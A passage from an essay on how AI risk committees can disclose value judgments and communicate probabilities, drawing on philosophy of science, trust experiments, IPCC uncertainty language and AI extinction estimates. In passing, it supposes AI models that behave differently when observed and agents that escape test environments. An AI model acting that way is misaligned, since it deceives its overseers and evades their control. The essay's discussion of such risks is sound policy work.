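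Something similar could happen to an AI committee. An experienced tester might suspect that a model behaves differently when observed but have no accepted way to measure this. If the committee wants only reasons that a newspaper reader could check, the tester may leave the suspicion out and report a benchmark score instead.

Nguyen does not want to abolish transparency, and accepts that aggressive oversight may be necessary when the stakes and the danger of corruption are high. Nguyen's examples are about disclosing technical reasoning, and the argument has less force against disclosing values. Metzen extends it to values because some value choices are hard to explain and experts may tidy up their explanations. But a bus driver can assess the claim "a missed incident is 19 times as bad as needless testing" about as well as an engineer. The committee could explain choices like that to the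 public and give its full technical reasoning to other experts, who can better judge a tester's hunch.

Hostile critics can also affect what experts are willing to write. Metzen cites work on climate science arguing that researchers who expect intimidation may understate their conclusions. The committee should answer objections in public, but its members need some privacy to try out ideas that may be wrong.

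### Other ways to set the standard

Even if disclosure works perfectly, some readers will learn only that they do not share the committee's values and will still lack advice they can use. John (2019), in *Epistemic risk paternalism*, uses the term "epistemic risk misalignment" for cases where scientists settle questions about the risk of error using values that their audience does not share. Philosophers have suggested several ways to deal with this problem. The table applies them to the committee's 10% estimate, which justifies testing at a threshold of 5% but not at 20%. The wording in the table is invented.

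| Approach | Who sets the standard | What the committee would publish |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed high standard | Scientists, for all public claims | "We have not established that an incident will occur." |
| Democratic values | The public or its representatives | "By the 5% standard that a citizens' panel set, the risk justifies testing." |
| User values | Whoever will use the advice | "For a ministry with a 20% threshold, the risk does not justify testing." |
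| Parallel results | Each reader | "The risk justifies testing at a 5% threshold but not at 20%." |

John proposed the fixed high standard in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (2015), using research on neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides. Boulicault and Schroeder (2021) explain the reasoning in *Public Trust in Science*. A scientist who worries about wild bees might announce, once 90% sure, that an insecticide harms them. Someone who worries more about crop yields might want near certainty, and so could not rely on the announcement. If scientists announced only near certainties, both could rely on everything they heard without investigating anyone's values.

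John's rule would keep experts from reporting much of what matters in AI risk. As Boulicault and Schroeder point out, a 70% chance that a substance is a serious carcinogen is reason enough to avoid it, yet scientists could not report it under the rule. John admits that the rule may leave scientists "unable (properly) to say very much at all" and suggests that they could share less certain results unofficially. The AI committee could not announce that an incident will happen. It could announce the 10% probability only if it were almost sure of the figure, which would take much better evidence about AI agents than anyone has. An official who would have acted on any probability above 5% would never see the estimate. If the committee briefed ministers privately and said nothing in public, a leak would make its silence look like a cover-up.

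Schroeder wants scientists to base their main results on democratic values, meaning those of the public or its representatives, and to allow clearly marked alternatives based on other values. The democratic values could come from surveys, referendums or deliberating citizens' panels. Scientists would exclude illegitimate values, such as racist ones, and correct those that rest on factual mistakes. People who disagree with the result would still have had a say, as in an election. If the citizens' panel decided that a missed incident was only 4 times as bad as needless testing, the committee would change its headline to say that the risk did not justify the tests.

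A democratic standard suits public decisions better than private ones. Schroeder imagines Sally, who is far more cautious about health than most people. If a study based on democratic values finds a pesticide safe, she should accept that the government may allow it, but she can reasonably refuse to use it in her garden. Likewise, a hospital could keep AI agents away from patient records even if the government had decided not to require tests.

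The democratic values may be hard to identify. Schroeder leaves open which public counts when research matters internationally, and an AI incident could start in one country and cause damage in another. Many citizens will also never have weighed a missed incident against a needless rule, so a quick survey might collect answers made up on the spot. A panel with time to learn about the subject would give better answers but cost more.

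Parker and Lusk (2019), in *Incorporating user values into climate services*, propose that experts find out which errors would most hurt the people who use their advice and give priority to avoiding them. Lusk (2020), in *Political Legitimacy in the Democratic View*, describes a water manager planning for Lake Mead, a reservoir on the Colorado River. The experts can apply the manager's values only when the evidence leaves it unclear which rainfall projection is most accurate. They can then use the projection with the most frequent drought, because overestimating the water supply could be disastrous.

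A ministry responsible for the electricity grid might tell the AI committee that a missed incident is 19 times as bad as needless testing, while an industry ministry might say 4 times. The committee would then advise the first to support testing and the second to oppose it. Each ministry would get advice that fitted its values, but the country needs one rule, and neither ministry is entitled to choose it for everybody. Lusk recognises this conflict with the democratic view and proposes that users' values can be legitimate, depending on how a society divides deliberation between stages. For instance, a ministry's values might properly shape a study it had commissioned if parliament later debated the rule in public.

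Experts who follow Parker and Lusk also have to avoid counting a user's caution twice. Suppose two equally good methods estimate a risk at 3% and 6%. The experts report 6% because the user fears missed incidents, and the user then applies a 5% threshold for action, chosen for the same reason. The user will act, even though the two estimates average 4.5%, which is below the threshold.

Parallel results let the committee avoid choosing anyone's values. It reports the answer at both thresholds and adds that the answer changes when a missed incident is 9 times as bad as needless testing. Officials on either side can use these results without a citizens' panel being organised first. The drawback is that ministers can quote whichever answer they like and attribute it to the committee. Parallel results also cannot remove doubt about the estimate. If the true chance could be anywhere from 4% to 25%,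 testing may be unjustified even at the 5% threshold, or justified even at the 20% threshold.

Boulicault and Schroeder suggest using John's high standard for research with little practical importance and democratic values for research that matters a great deal. An AI committee could make a similar division within a single report. It should hold factual claims, such as whether agents escaped from a particular test environment, to a high standard, because people with all kinds of values will rely on them. For the verdict on testing, the best default is to give parallel results, with the break-even ratio in the summary. If a parliament or a citizens' panel has already set a threshold, the committee should give the result at that threshold first, with the others next to it.

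## How audiences react when experts disclose values or advocate a policy

Stephen John warns that scientists can lose the public's trust by being open about their values. Researchers have tested this prediction by showing people an invented expert and asking what they think of that person. Others have tested what happens when advisers disclose a financial interest, back a policy or endorse a politician. Most of these experiments are not about AI, so how far each result applies to AI depends on what the researchers showed people and whom they asked.

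### Stating a personal priority

Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, ran two online experiments about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in many plastics that may interfere with hormones. Participants read that a fictional Dr Riley Spence had studied such chemicals for decades and that scientists disagreed about BPA's risks. They then saw one version of the final slide of a talk by Spence. Depending on the version, Spence said that economic growth should be a top national priority, said that public health should be one, or mentioned no values. In each case, Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't.

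The 494 participants in the first experiment were US adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They rated Spence on two seven-point scales. One averaged ratings of seven personal qualities, such as competence and honesty. The other averaged answers to seven questions about trust, such as whether Spence would report all sides of the research fairly to Congress. Spence scored 0.75 points lower on personal qualities and 0.89 lower on trust when putting economic growth first than when mentioning no values. When putting public health first, Spence scored 0.31 and 0.46 points lower, respectively.

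In the second experiment, with 482 new participants, Spence recommended stronger or weaker regulation of BPA instead of summarising the evidence. Putting growth first lowered the two ratings by 0.55 and 1.05 points, while putting public health first made no statistically significant difference.

Elliott and colleagues asked participants beforehand which of the two priorities they favoured. The table shows how much each group's trust in Spence changed when Spence stated values, compared with when Spence reached the same conclusion without mentioning any. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

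| Participant favours | Spence favours | BPA is harmless | BPA is harmful | Regulate less | Regulate more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | Public health | −0.19 | −0.92* | −0.41 | −0.06 |
| Public health | Economic growth | −1.64* | −0.67* | −1.96* | −0.92* |
| Economic growth | Public health | −0.47 | −0.42 | −0.48 | −0.57 |
| Economic growth | Economic growth | −1.01* | 0.10 | −0.74 | 0.11 |

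Stating values did not significantly raise trust in any group, even among people who shared them. Participants who favoured public health trusted a like-minded Spence 0.92 points less when Spence concluded that BPA was harmful. Elliott and colleagues think people suspect scientists of reasoning their way to the conclusion they wanted. This drop in trust disappeared when Spence recommended more regulation, perhaps because people expect values to matter in policy. Each figure in the table comes from a group of 67 to 171 people, and Elliott and colleagues call their results exploratory.

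*Values disclosures and trust in science* (Hicks and Lobato, 2022) reports a repeat of the first experiment with 988 US adults. Stating values lowered Spence's rating by 0.12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.28 to a gain of 0.04. The same analysis of the original data gave a loss of 0.52. The new result is consistent with a small loss, but not with one that large.

Hicks and Lobato found no benefit from shared values either. Participants rated a like-minded Spence 0.47 points higher than one who disagreed with them, but most of this difference came from a general preference for a Spence who valued public health. Even participants who favoured growth generally preferred that Spence. Because most participants favoured public health, the like-minded Spence was usually the one who valued it too. When the researchers adjusted for this preference, the advantage fell to about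 0.1 points and was no longer significant.

Spence's conclusion mattered much more. Participants rated Spence 5.47 out of 7 on average when Spence found that BPA was harmful and 4.48 when Spence found that it was not. Elliott and colleagues had found a similar gap. Spence also scored about 0.65 points higher when described as valuing public health than when described as valuing economic growth. Hicks and Lobato had not planned that comparison, and it does not show that a scientist who values public health is rated higher than one who discloses no values.

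Several differences between the two studies might explain why the penalty almost disappeared. Hicks and Lobato used a different recruitment website, which balanced the sample by age, sex and race, and an established questionnaire on trustworthiness. They also collected their data in October 2021, and they suggest that the pandemic may have accustomed people to scientists who talk about protecting public health. Their method of analysis differed too, but it cannot explain the change, because the penalty still appears when they apply that method to the original data. They did not repeat the experiment on policy recommendations, so those results still rest on one sample of 482 Americans.

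AI experts who state a personal priority should therefore not expect to gain trust, and they probably won't lose much. The effect of the conclusion is more awkward. If it holds for AI, a tester who reports that a model is dangerous will seem more trustworthy than one who reports that it is safe, regardless of how good their tests were. It may not hold, because many people use AI every day and like it, while hardly anyone is attached to BPA.

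Neither study tested the most useful kinds of disclosure. Spence stated a priority but never explained how it had affected the research. Readers may react differently to a committee that discloses that it treated a missed incident as 19 times as bad as needless testing, or that gives its result at two thresholds.

### Admitting a financial interest

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that people who learn of an adviser's financial interest discount the advice too little, and that disclosure makes the advice itself worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in full. The 147 participants, all students at Carnegie Mellon University, acted as either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely,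 knew that each held between $10 and $30, and sent the estimators a suggested value.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In some of those cases, the estimator saw a note disclosing this incentive in large bold type under the advice.

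| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, no warning | Adviser gains from high guesses, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

The warning raised the advice by $4 but widened the gap between advice and guess by less than $2.50. Either of the two effects Metzen describes, moral licensing and strategic exaggeration, could explain the higher advice. Estimators made larger errors and earned about a fifth less, although the drop in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

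After a warning, individual guesses were further off, but the average guess was almost exactly right. The accurate average doesn't support disclosure, because it was accidental. People tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore ran a second experiment with 261 people, in which estimators guessed the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses with help from an adviser. Participants had detailed information about each house, and each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested an average of $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 when they had to disclose this incentive in their own handwriting. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice more heavily, but they still guessed nearly $230,000 and earned over a third less than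 estimators who received no disclosure.

People struggle to ignore a number even when they know where it came from. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some were told that the figure came from a person who wanted them to answer too high or too low. These warnings did not significantly change their answers. If an AI company publishes a 1% estimate of a risk, officials' own estimates may stay close to 1% even after they discount the company's figure. Officials could ask people with no stake in the company to estimate the risk before seeing that figure.

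Disclosure has worked better in some later experiments. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews studies in which it reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect, when recipients could punish bad advice, or when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that many advisers in these studies knew roughly the right answer and lied about it, which made them easy to catch. Real advisers with a conflict of interest often believe what they say. The objection is fair, though Cain is defending earlier work. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations at stake, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse. They add that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

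Long-range forecasts about AI are closer to Cain's experiments than to those in which disclosure worked better. Nobody can promptly check a five-year estimate of loss of control, and an expert at an AI company may sincerely believe a figure that suits the company. Disclosure should work better for claims that outsiders can check, such as how often an agent escaped from a test environment.

There are two reasons to expect better results with AI advice than in these experiments. The advisers in the experiments worked alone and were paid more the higher the other person guessed, whereas a committee member has colleagues who can object and rarely has so direct an incentive. Cain also expects disclosure to help experienced recipients, including managers in government agencies. An official who has read 20 company safety reports may correct for bias better than someone who reads about one in a newspaper.

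### Recommending a policy

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether scientists lose credibility when they advocate. They showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him, with varying degrees of advocacy. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that Wilson could discuss policy options, urge people to act or even make one specific recommendation without losing credibility. He lost credibility only when he called for new nuclear power plants. ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reports that in the other five versions, Wilson's colleagues did not lose credibility either.

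Kotcher and others from the same university then varied the topic as well as the policy in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017). They gave 2,453 US adults a newspaper article in which Wilson described the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some versions stopped there, and others added a mild or a controversial proposal. For flu, the mild proposal was a law requiring signs about hand washing, and the controversial one was a law requiring everyone to get a yearly flu shot.

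Advocating compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. Of the other three strong proposals, the one on severe weather raised it by 0.26 points, and those on marijuana and climate change made no significant difference. Mild proposals on severe weather and climate change also raised it. In a pre-test, people had rated compulsory flu shots the most controversial of the four strong proposals and the severe weather proposal the least.

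Credibility thus seems to depend more on what a scientist advocates than on whether the scientist advocates at all. This probably applies to AI too, though all these participants were American and each read only one text by one invented scientist. Proposing that companies report serious incidents may not reduce an expert's credibility, while proposing a ban on training larger models might reduce it, as advocating compulsory flu shots did. Even then, an expert who believes that a ban would prevent a catastrophe should accept losing a third of a point in credibility. Studies of a single Facebook post or newspaper article cannot show how trust in an official report changes when its chair also campaigns for years.

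The best evidence from outside the United States is an opinion survey of 71,922 people, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025). About 83% agreed that scientists should communicate with the public about science. Only 49% agreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, while 23% disagreed and the rest took neither side. About 52% wanted scientists to be more involved in policymaking, with less support among conservative and right-leaning people. AI experts in most countries can expect broad support if they inform the public and a more divided response if they campaign. But the questions were about scientists in general and didn't mention a particular policy, so respondents may have been thinking of a doctor who recommends vaccination rather than an AI company employee who wants a law changed.

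### Endorsing a candidate

In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, measured the endorsement's effect in an experiment with 4,260 Americans the following summer. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

Donald Trump's supporters trusted *Nature* much less after reading about its endorsement of Joe Biden. Their belief that the journal was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and their belief in its impartiality fell by 0.63. The effect was two to three times as large among those who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened. Biden's supporters trusted the journal only slightly more, and there was little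 sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of either candidate.

Zhang also let participants request articles on how well vaccines worked against the new virus variants then spreading in the United States. Among Trump supporters who had read about the new design, 37% requested an article from *Nature*. Reading about the endorsement instead lowered that share by 14 percentage points. It also reduced their trust in American scientists generally by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, though those scientists had no part in the endorsement. Another experiment found that journals' endorsements reduced trust in science too, especially among conservatives. One of its researchers describes it in The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election*.

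These results come from one polarised country during a pandemic, and they concern elections rather than policies. They still give bodies that advise on AI a good reason to stay out of elections, because people who distrust an adviser may also stop reading their safety information. Endorsing an AI law could have a similar effect if voters associate the law with one party. If the parties agree about the law, the experiments on climate and flu are probably a better guide.

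### Company researchers and AI

Researchers at AI companies face suspicion before they disclose anything. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* describes a US survey in which 70% of respondents thought scientists would not publish a finding that ran counter to the interests of the organisation running the study. In a 2019 survey reported in *Signaling the trustworthiness of science*, 63% of Americans said that whether scientists disclose their funders matters in deciding whether to believe a finding. That is reason enough for company researchers to disclose their employer's interest, though Cain's experiments suggest that many readers will not correct properly for that interest.

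A finding against the employer's interest may be more convincing. In the first experiment by Elliott and colleagues, participants who favoured public health trusted Spence, when described as a scientist who valued economic growth, 1.64 points less for finding BPA harmless, but only 0.67 points less for finding it harmful. An AI company's researcher who reports that the company's own model failed a safety test could be more convincing for the same reason. However, this analogy rests on an experiment about one chemical, and Hicks and Lobato did not retest this part of the result.

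In *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors*, American adults read a medical scientist's account of the values behind developing AI for diagnosis. Participants who saw the scientist as benevolent identified more with them, and those who identified more were more likely to hold beliefs consistent with the story. The study recommends that scientists talk about their altruistic motives rather than their credentials. But this scientist was building a medical tool, not estimating a danger. A company could also use a moving story just as easily to promote a weak safety claim.

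An AI committee could test its own wording by showing some readers its 10% estimate alone and others the same estimate with the 19-to-1 assumption. Some versions could name a university as the source and others an AI company. The committee should check whether readers understood the estimate and corrected for the source's interest, as well as whether they liked the experts. Elliott and colleagues paid each participant 75 cents, and paying 1,000 readers at that rate would cost $750.

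## Stating likelihood and confidence in words and numbers

A committee that estimates a probability of 10% can report it as "10%", "unlikely" or "a small chance", and can also say how confident it is in the estimate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors a fixed vocabulary for this, and psychologists have tested that vocabulary on thousands of readers.

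### The IPCC's two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes likelihood, the probability of an outcome, from confidence, which is how well the evidence and expert agreement support a finding. An expert might give a 50% probability both to a fair coin landing heads and to an AI harm occurring within five years, but be very confident in the first figure and have hardly any confidence in the second.

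To choose a confidence level, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. Confidence increases with both ratings, in five levels from "very low" to "very high". A level such as "high confidence" does not stand for any percentage. No formula converts the two ratings into a level, so authors have some freedom. They must also write a "traceable account" that describes the evidence and agreement behind each key finding.

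Likelihood words do stand for percentages. The table shows the IPCC's scale and which terms fit an estimate of 4% and one of 12%.

| Term | Probability | Fits 4% | Fits 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | No | No |
| Very likely | 90–100% | No | No |
| Likely | 66–100% | No | No |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | No | No |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Yes | Yes |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Yes | No |
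| Extremely unlikely (optional) | 0–5% | Yes | No |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | No | No |

Mastrandrea and colleagues tell report authors to give the likelihood of an event only when their confidence is high or very high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report only their ratings of evidence and agreement. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. When authors know enough to give a range such as 90–95%, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer the numbers to the words.

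Almost any five-year forecast of AI agents escaping control would fail the confidence test, because the evidence is thin and some experts think a severe loss of control is implausible. Under a strict reading of the guidance, a committee would write "limited evidence, low agreement", explain what the risk depends on and give no probability. That is honest, but a minister could not learn from it whether the risk is above 5%. The IPCC itself has been more flexible. It judged, with medium confidence, that 1983–2012 was likely the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years. An AI committee could likewise give a probability and state its low confidence alongside it.

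Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that a leading AI research conference should learn from the IPCC, and presents calibrated terms as a way to reflect disagreement honestly. Likelihood words alone don't show how much experts disagree. The average estimate is 20% if every expert on a committee says 20%, but also if half say 1% and half say 39%. If the committee writes "unlikely" in both cases, readers need the agreement rating to distinguish them.

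Likelihoods can also come from very different calculations. Dethier (2023) points out in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that IPCC authors use both frequentist statistics, which treat probability as a long-run frequency, and Bayesian statistics, which treat it as a degree of belief. Dethier concludes that the reports' likelihood terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim according to some method. In a report on AI, "4%" could be the share of tests in which an agent escaped or one engineer's hunch, so the drafter should specify which.

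### What a minister loses with only the label

Suppose a committee puts the chance of one kind of AI incident at 4% and the chance of another, equally damaging kind at 12%. A minister who is given these numbers and uses the 5% threshold from the 19-to-1 example would act on the second risk but not the first.

If the committee uses only the IPCC's usual labels, the minister reads that the first incident is "very unlikely" and the second "unlikely". "Very unlikely" covers 0–10% and "unlikely" covers 0–33%, so either risk could be above or below 5%. Because the IPCC's ranges overlap by design, the minister can only guess that the committee would have used "very unlikely" for anything under 10%, and that the second risk is therefore between 10% and 33%. The committee could use the optional term "extremely unlikely" (0–5%) to show that the first risk is no higher than 5%, but the minister still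 couldn't tell whether the second is above or below that level.

If a needless precaution causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed incident a loss of 19, the earlier formula gives the 4% risk an expected loss of 0.96 from acting and 0.76 from waiting. A minister who acts because the label sounded worrying adds 0.20 to the expected loss. For the 12% risk, the expected loss is 0.88 from acting and 2.28 from waiting, so a minister who waits because "unlikely" sounded reassuring adds 1.40, seven times as much. Moving the labels' boundaries would not solve the problem, because another minister may have a threshold of 1% or 20%.

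### How readers interpret the words

The minister in this example at least knows the IPCC's ranges. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), 223 people from around the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimated the probability its authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could click a button to open the IPCC's conversion table, and some saw a numerical range printed beside each term. The table compares the median estimates, with the first two groups combined.

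| Term | IPCC range | No range in the sentence | Range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the sentence, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same value. That reader would have seen the minister's 4% and 12% risks as identical, and both as far too high to ignore. Only 7.5% of the people who could open the conversion table gave a range for "very unlikely" that fitted the IPCC's, compared with 4.6% of those who had no table. A drafter who puts the definitions in an annex should expect a similarly small benefit.

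Even when the sentence included the numerical range, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 17%, well outside that range. This may be partly because Budescu and colleagues had reworded some sentences into double negatives, such as one saying that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. However, they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

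*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study that found the same pattern well beyond Illinois, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the ranges beside the words brought their answers closer to the IPCC's meaning and helped them tell the terms apart. It also made interpretations more consistent across languages, which matters to any panel whose reports the United Nations will translate. Even so, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 40% of people interpreted the words as the IPCC did when they also had the numbers, compared with 27% when they had the words alone.

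Budescu proposes changing the ranges to match ordinary usage. The researchers derived new ranges from American answers, and about 40% of British and Australian interpretations fitted them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. But one version of the new scale puts "very unlikely" at 0–15%, which would give the minister's 4% and 12% risks the same label. Budescu's other proposal, which suits AI reports better, is to print a range every time and make it narrower than the default if the evidence allows. A committee could then write "very unlikely (3–5%)". In the 2009 experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower estimates, so they noticed the extra precision.

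Another drawback of "unlikely" is that it draws attention to reasons why something won't happen, whereas "a small probability" draws attention to reasons why it might. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report eight experiments with 4,150 people. In the first, British participants took "unlikely" to mean about 19% and "a small probability" to mean about 15%. Yet 53% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 26% when the scientist spoke of "a small probability". People also tended to apply "unlikely" to extreme outcomes that none of the climate models had produced.

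In a later experiment, people inferred about as much scientific agreement from "10–33%" as from "a small probability". The wording made no difference to how worried they were, so drafters need not fear that dropping "unlikely" will cause panic. But wording may affect what people do. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less willing to evacuate when a landslide was called "unlikely" than when it was given "a small probability". For the minister's first risk, "a 4% chance" is shorter than "very unlikely" and harder to misread.

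### Whether hedging can remove value choices

The philosopher Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) responds to Rudner and Douglas's argument from inductive risk. Betz argues that it works only if scientists have to assert or deny plain claims, such as "dioxins cause cancer". They can instead weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, for example by giving a range, stating the assumptions a result depends on, or reporting that an outcome is possible given current knowledge. Betz thinks advisers should be as sure of what they report as policymakers are that plutonium is toxic or that coal burns. Elected officials can then decide how much risk to accept.

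Katie Steele had already given a reason for doubt in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, first published in 2012. Advisers often have to report on a standard scale that is less precise than their beliefs. When a belief does not fit neatly into one category, the adviser must choose one, and the consequences of a mistake bear on that choice.

An expert who thinks the chance of an AI incident is between 8% and 12% must choose between "very unlikely", which stops at 10%, and "unlikely", which covers 0 to 33%. On Steele's account, an expert worried about missing an incident has reason to pick "unlikely", and one worried about needless rules has reason to pick "very unlikely". Betz could reply that "unlikely" is true across the expert's whole range, so the expert can choose it without making a value judgment. That reasoning is valid, but the median reader in Illinois took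 "unlikely" to mean 24% even when shown the range, so this choice would leave that reader believing the risk was at least twice as high as the expert did.

Betz is right if the expert can write "8–12%" instead. The whole range is above the minister's 5% threshold, so the minister can act without adopting the expert's values. For the smaller risk, the expert might write "2–8%". That range includes the threshold, so the minister, not the expert, must decide how cautious to be, as Betz wants.

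The expert still has to choose how wide to make the range. Heather Douglas, whom Betz quotes, objects that judging an uncertainty estimate accurate enough is itself a value judgment, because the estimate could be wrong too. Betz would have the expert keep weakening the claim. But the expert might have to widen the range from 2–8% to 0–60% to be as sure of it as of the toxicity of plutonium, and no minister could use a range that wide. "An incident is possible" is even less likely to be wrong, but it is equally true of the 4% risk and the 12% risk. Critics also point out that someone has to decide which doubts are reasonable.

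Betz presents the IPCC's guidance as a model of value-free advice. The guidance partly supports him, since it allows authors to report less when they know less. But in it Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn authors that they can frame findings to minimise either false positives or false negatives, and that this choice affects which information they emphasise. The warning strongly supports Steele's view that such advice involves value judgments.

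Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022), in *Science advice*, consider a different rule, under which scientists should say whatever they expect to make policymakers' beliefs most accurate. Under this rule, an expert who believes a risk is 4%, and knows that the minister hears "very unlikely" as 17%, should use a different phrase. The rule fits Budescu's results well, but Blessenohl and Sarikaya acknowledge that it seems to require lying when a lie would make the policymaker's belief more accurate. The expert might call the risk "exceptionally unlikely", which means under 1%, because the minister would then arrive at 4%. Printing "4%" should lead the minister to the same estimate without a lie.

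The philosopher Stamenkovic combines Betz's approach with a model from Sven Ove Hansson that separates established scientific knowledge from less certain claims that people may still act on. In an AI report, "the agent escaped in 3 of 20 tests" would belong to the first group and "10% within five years" to the second. Betz's standard can then apply to the first group, where experts can meet it. For forecasts, a committee can give a range and state how sure it is of that range, for example "we are about 90% sure that the chance is between 2% and 8%". Readers can then see the one remaining value choice, which is the 90%.

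### Numbers for human extinction

A forecast that AI will cause human extinction is much harder to support than one about a $1 billion incident. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier drivers, and an astronomer can estimate the risk from an asteroid using physics. Nobody has comparable past cases or a comparable theory for extinction by AI, so the estimates rest on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for a government to impose burdensome restrictions on everyone because of such a judgment.

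They also doubt that a good forecasting record helps, because scores on ordinary questions are weak evidence of skill with very rare events. One common method scores a forecast by the square of its error, so lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster puts extinction at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000. If extinction does not happen, their scores differ by only 0.0001. If they give 60% and 70% to an ordinary event that happens, their scores differ by 0.07, 700 times as much. A forecaster could therefore overstate the probability of every remote catastrophe a hundredfold and still have an excellent record.

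Survey estimates also call for caution because they can depend on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked different groups how likely it was that AI would lead to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% when the question gave the cause as "future AI advances" and 10% when it gave the cause as human inability to control future AI systems. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so the second probability cannot logically be higher than the first. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

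The choice of experts also affects the estimate. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% for extinction by AI before 2100. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%, even after months of discussion. When the institute separately asked members of the public for odds of "1 in X", with examples of rare events, instead of a percentage, the median fell from a few per cent to less than one in a million. Both the survey and the tournament predate the AI agents of 2026, so drafters should date the figures when quoting them.

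A risk judgment stated without numbers still involves guesswork. An official who would regulate any risk of 5% or more, and who decides against a rule, is acting as if the risk were below 5%. If the risk is described only as "a remote possibility," others cannot see that estimate to challenge it. Two experts who both write "a serious risk" may also believe they agree when one means 0.1% and the other 30%. In *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the decision-making researcher Baruch Fischhoff argues that experts owe decision-makers a candid account of what they do and do not know. He adds that advice can be so hesitant that other people's overstated claims displace it.

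Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons not to let a single extinction estimate trigger a law, but their case is weaker against publishing estimates to show readers how far a policy depends on them. If the chance of extinction is 10%, acting is worthwhile if extinction is more than 9 times as bad as a needless policy. If the chance is 0.38%, extinction has to be about 262 times as bad. Most people would say that extinction is far worse than that compared with some unnecessary safety tests, so the gap between the two estimates may not matter for testing. It could matter a great deal for a worldwide halt to AI development, which would cost much more. The calculation assumes that the policy removes the whole risk, and a policy that removes a hundredth of it would need a ratio about a hundred times as high. If the true risk is below one in a million, the case for expensive measures is weaker still.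 Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be worthwhile over a wide range of estimates, and a committee needs to publish the range to identify those policies.

### Phrases that set the burden of proof

Drafters who avoid numbers often use phrases such as "no evidence of" and "cannot rule out". Each phrase suggests which side has to prove its case, even though it sounds cautious.

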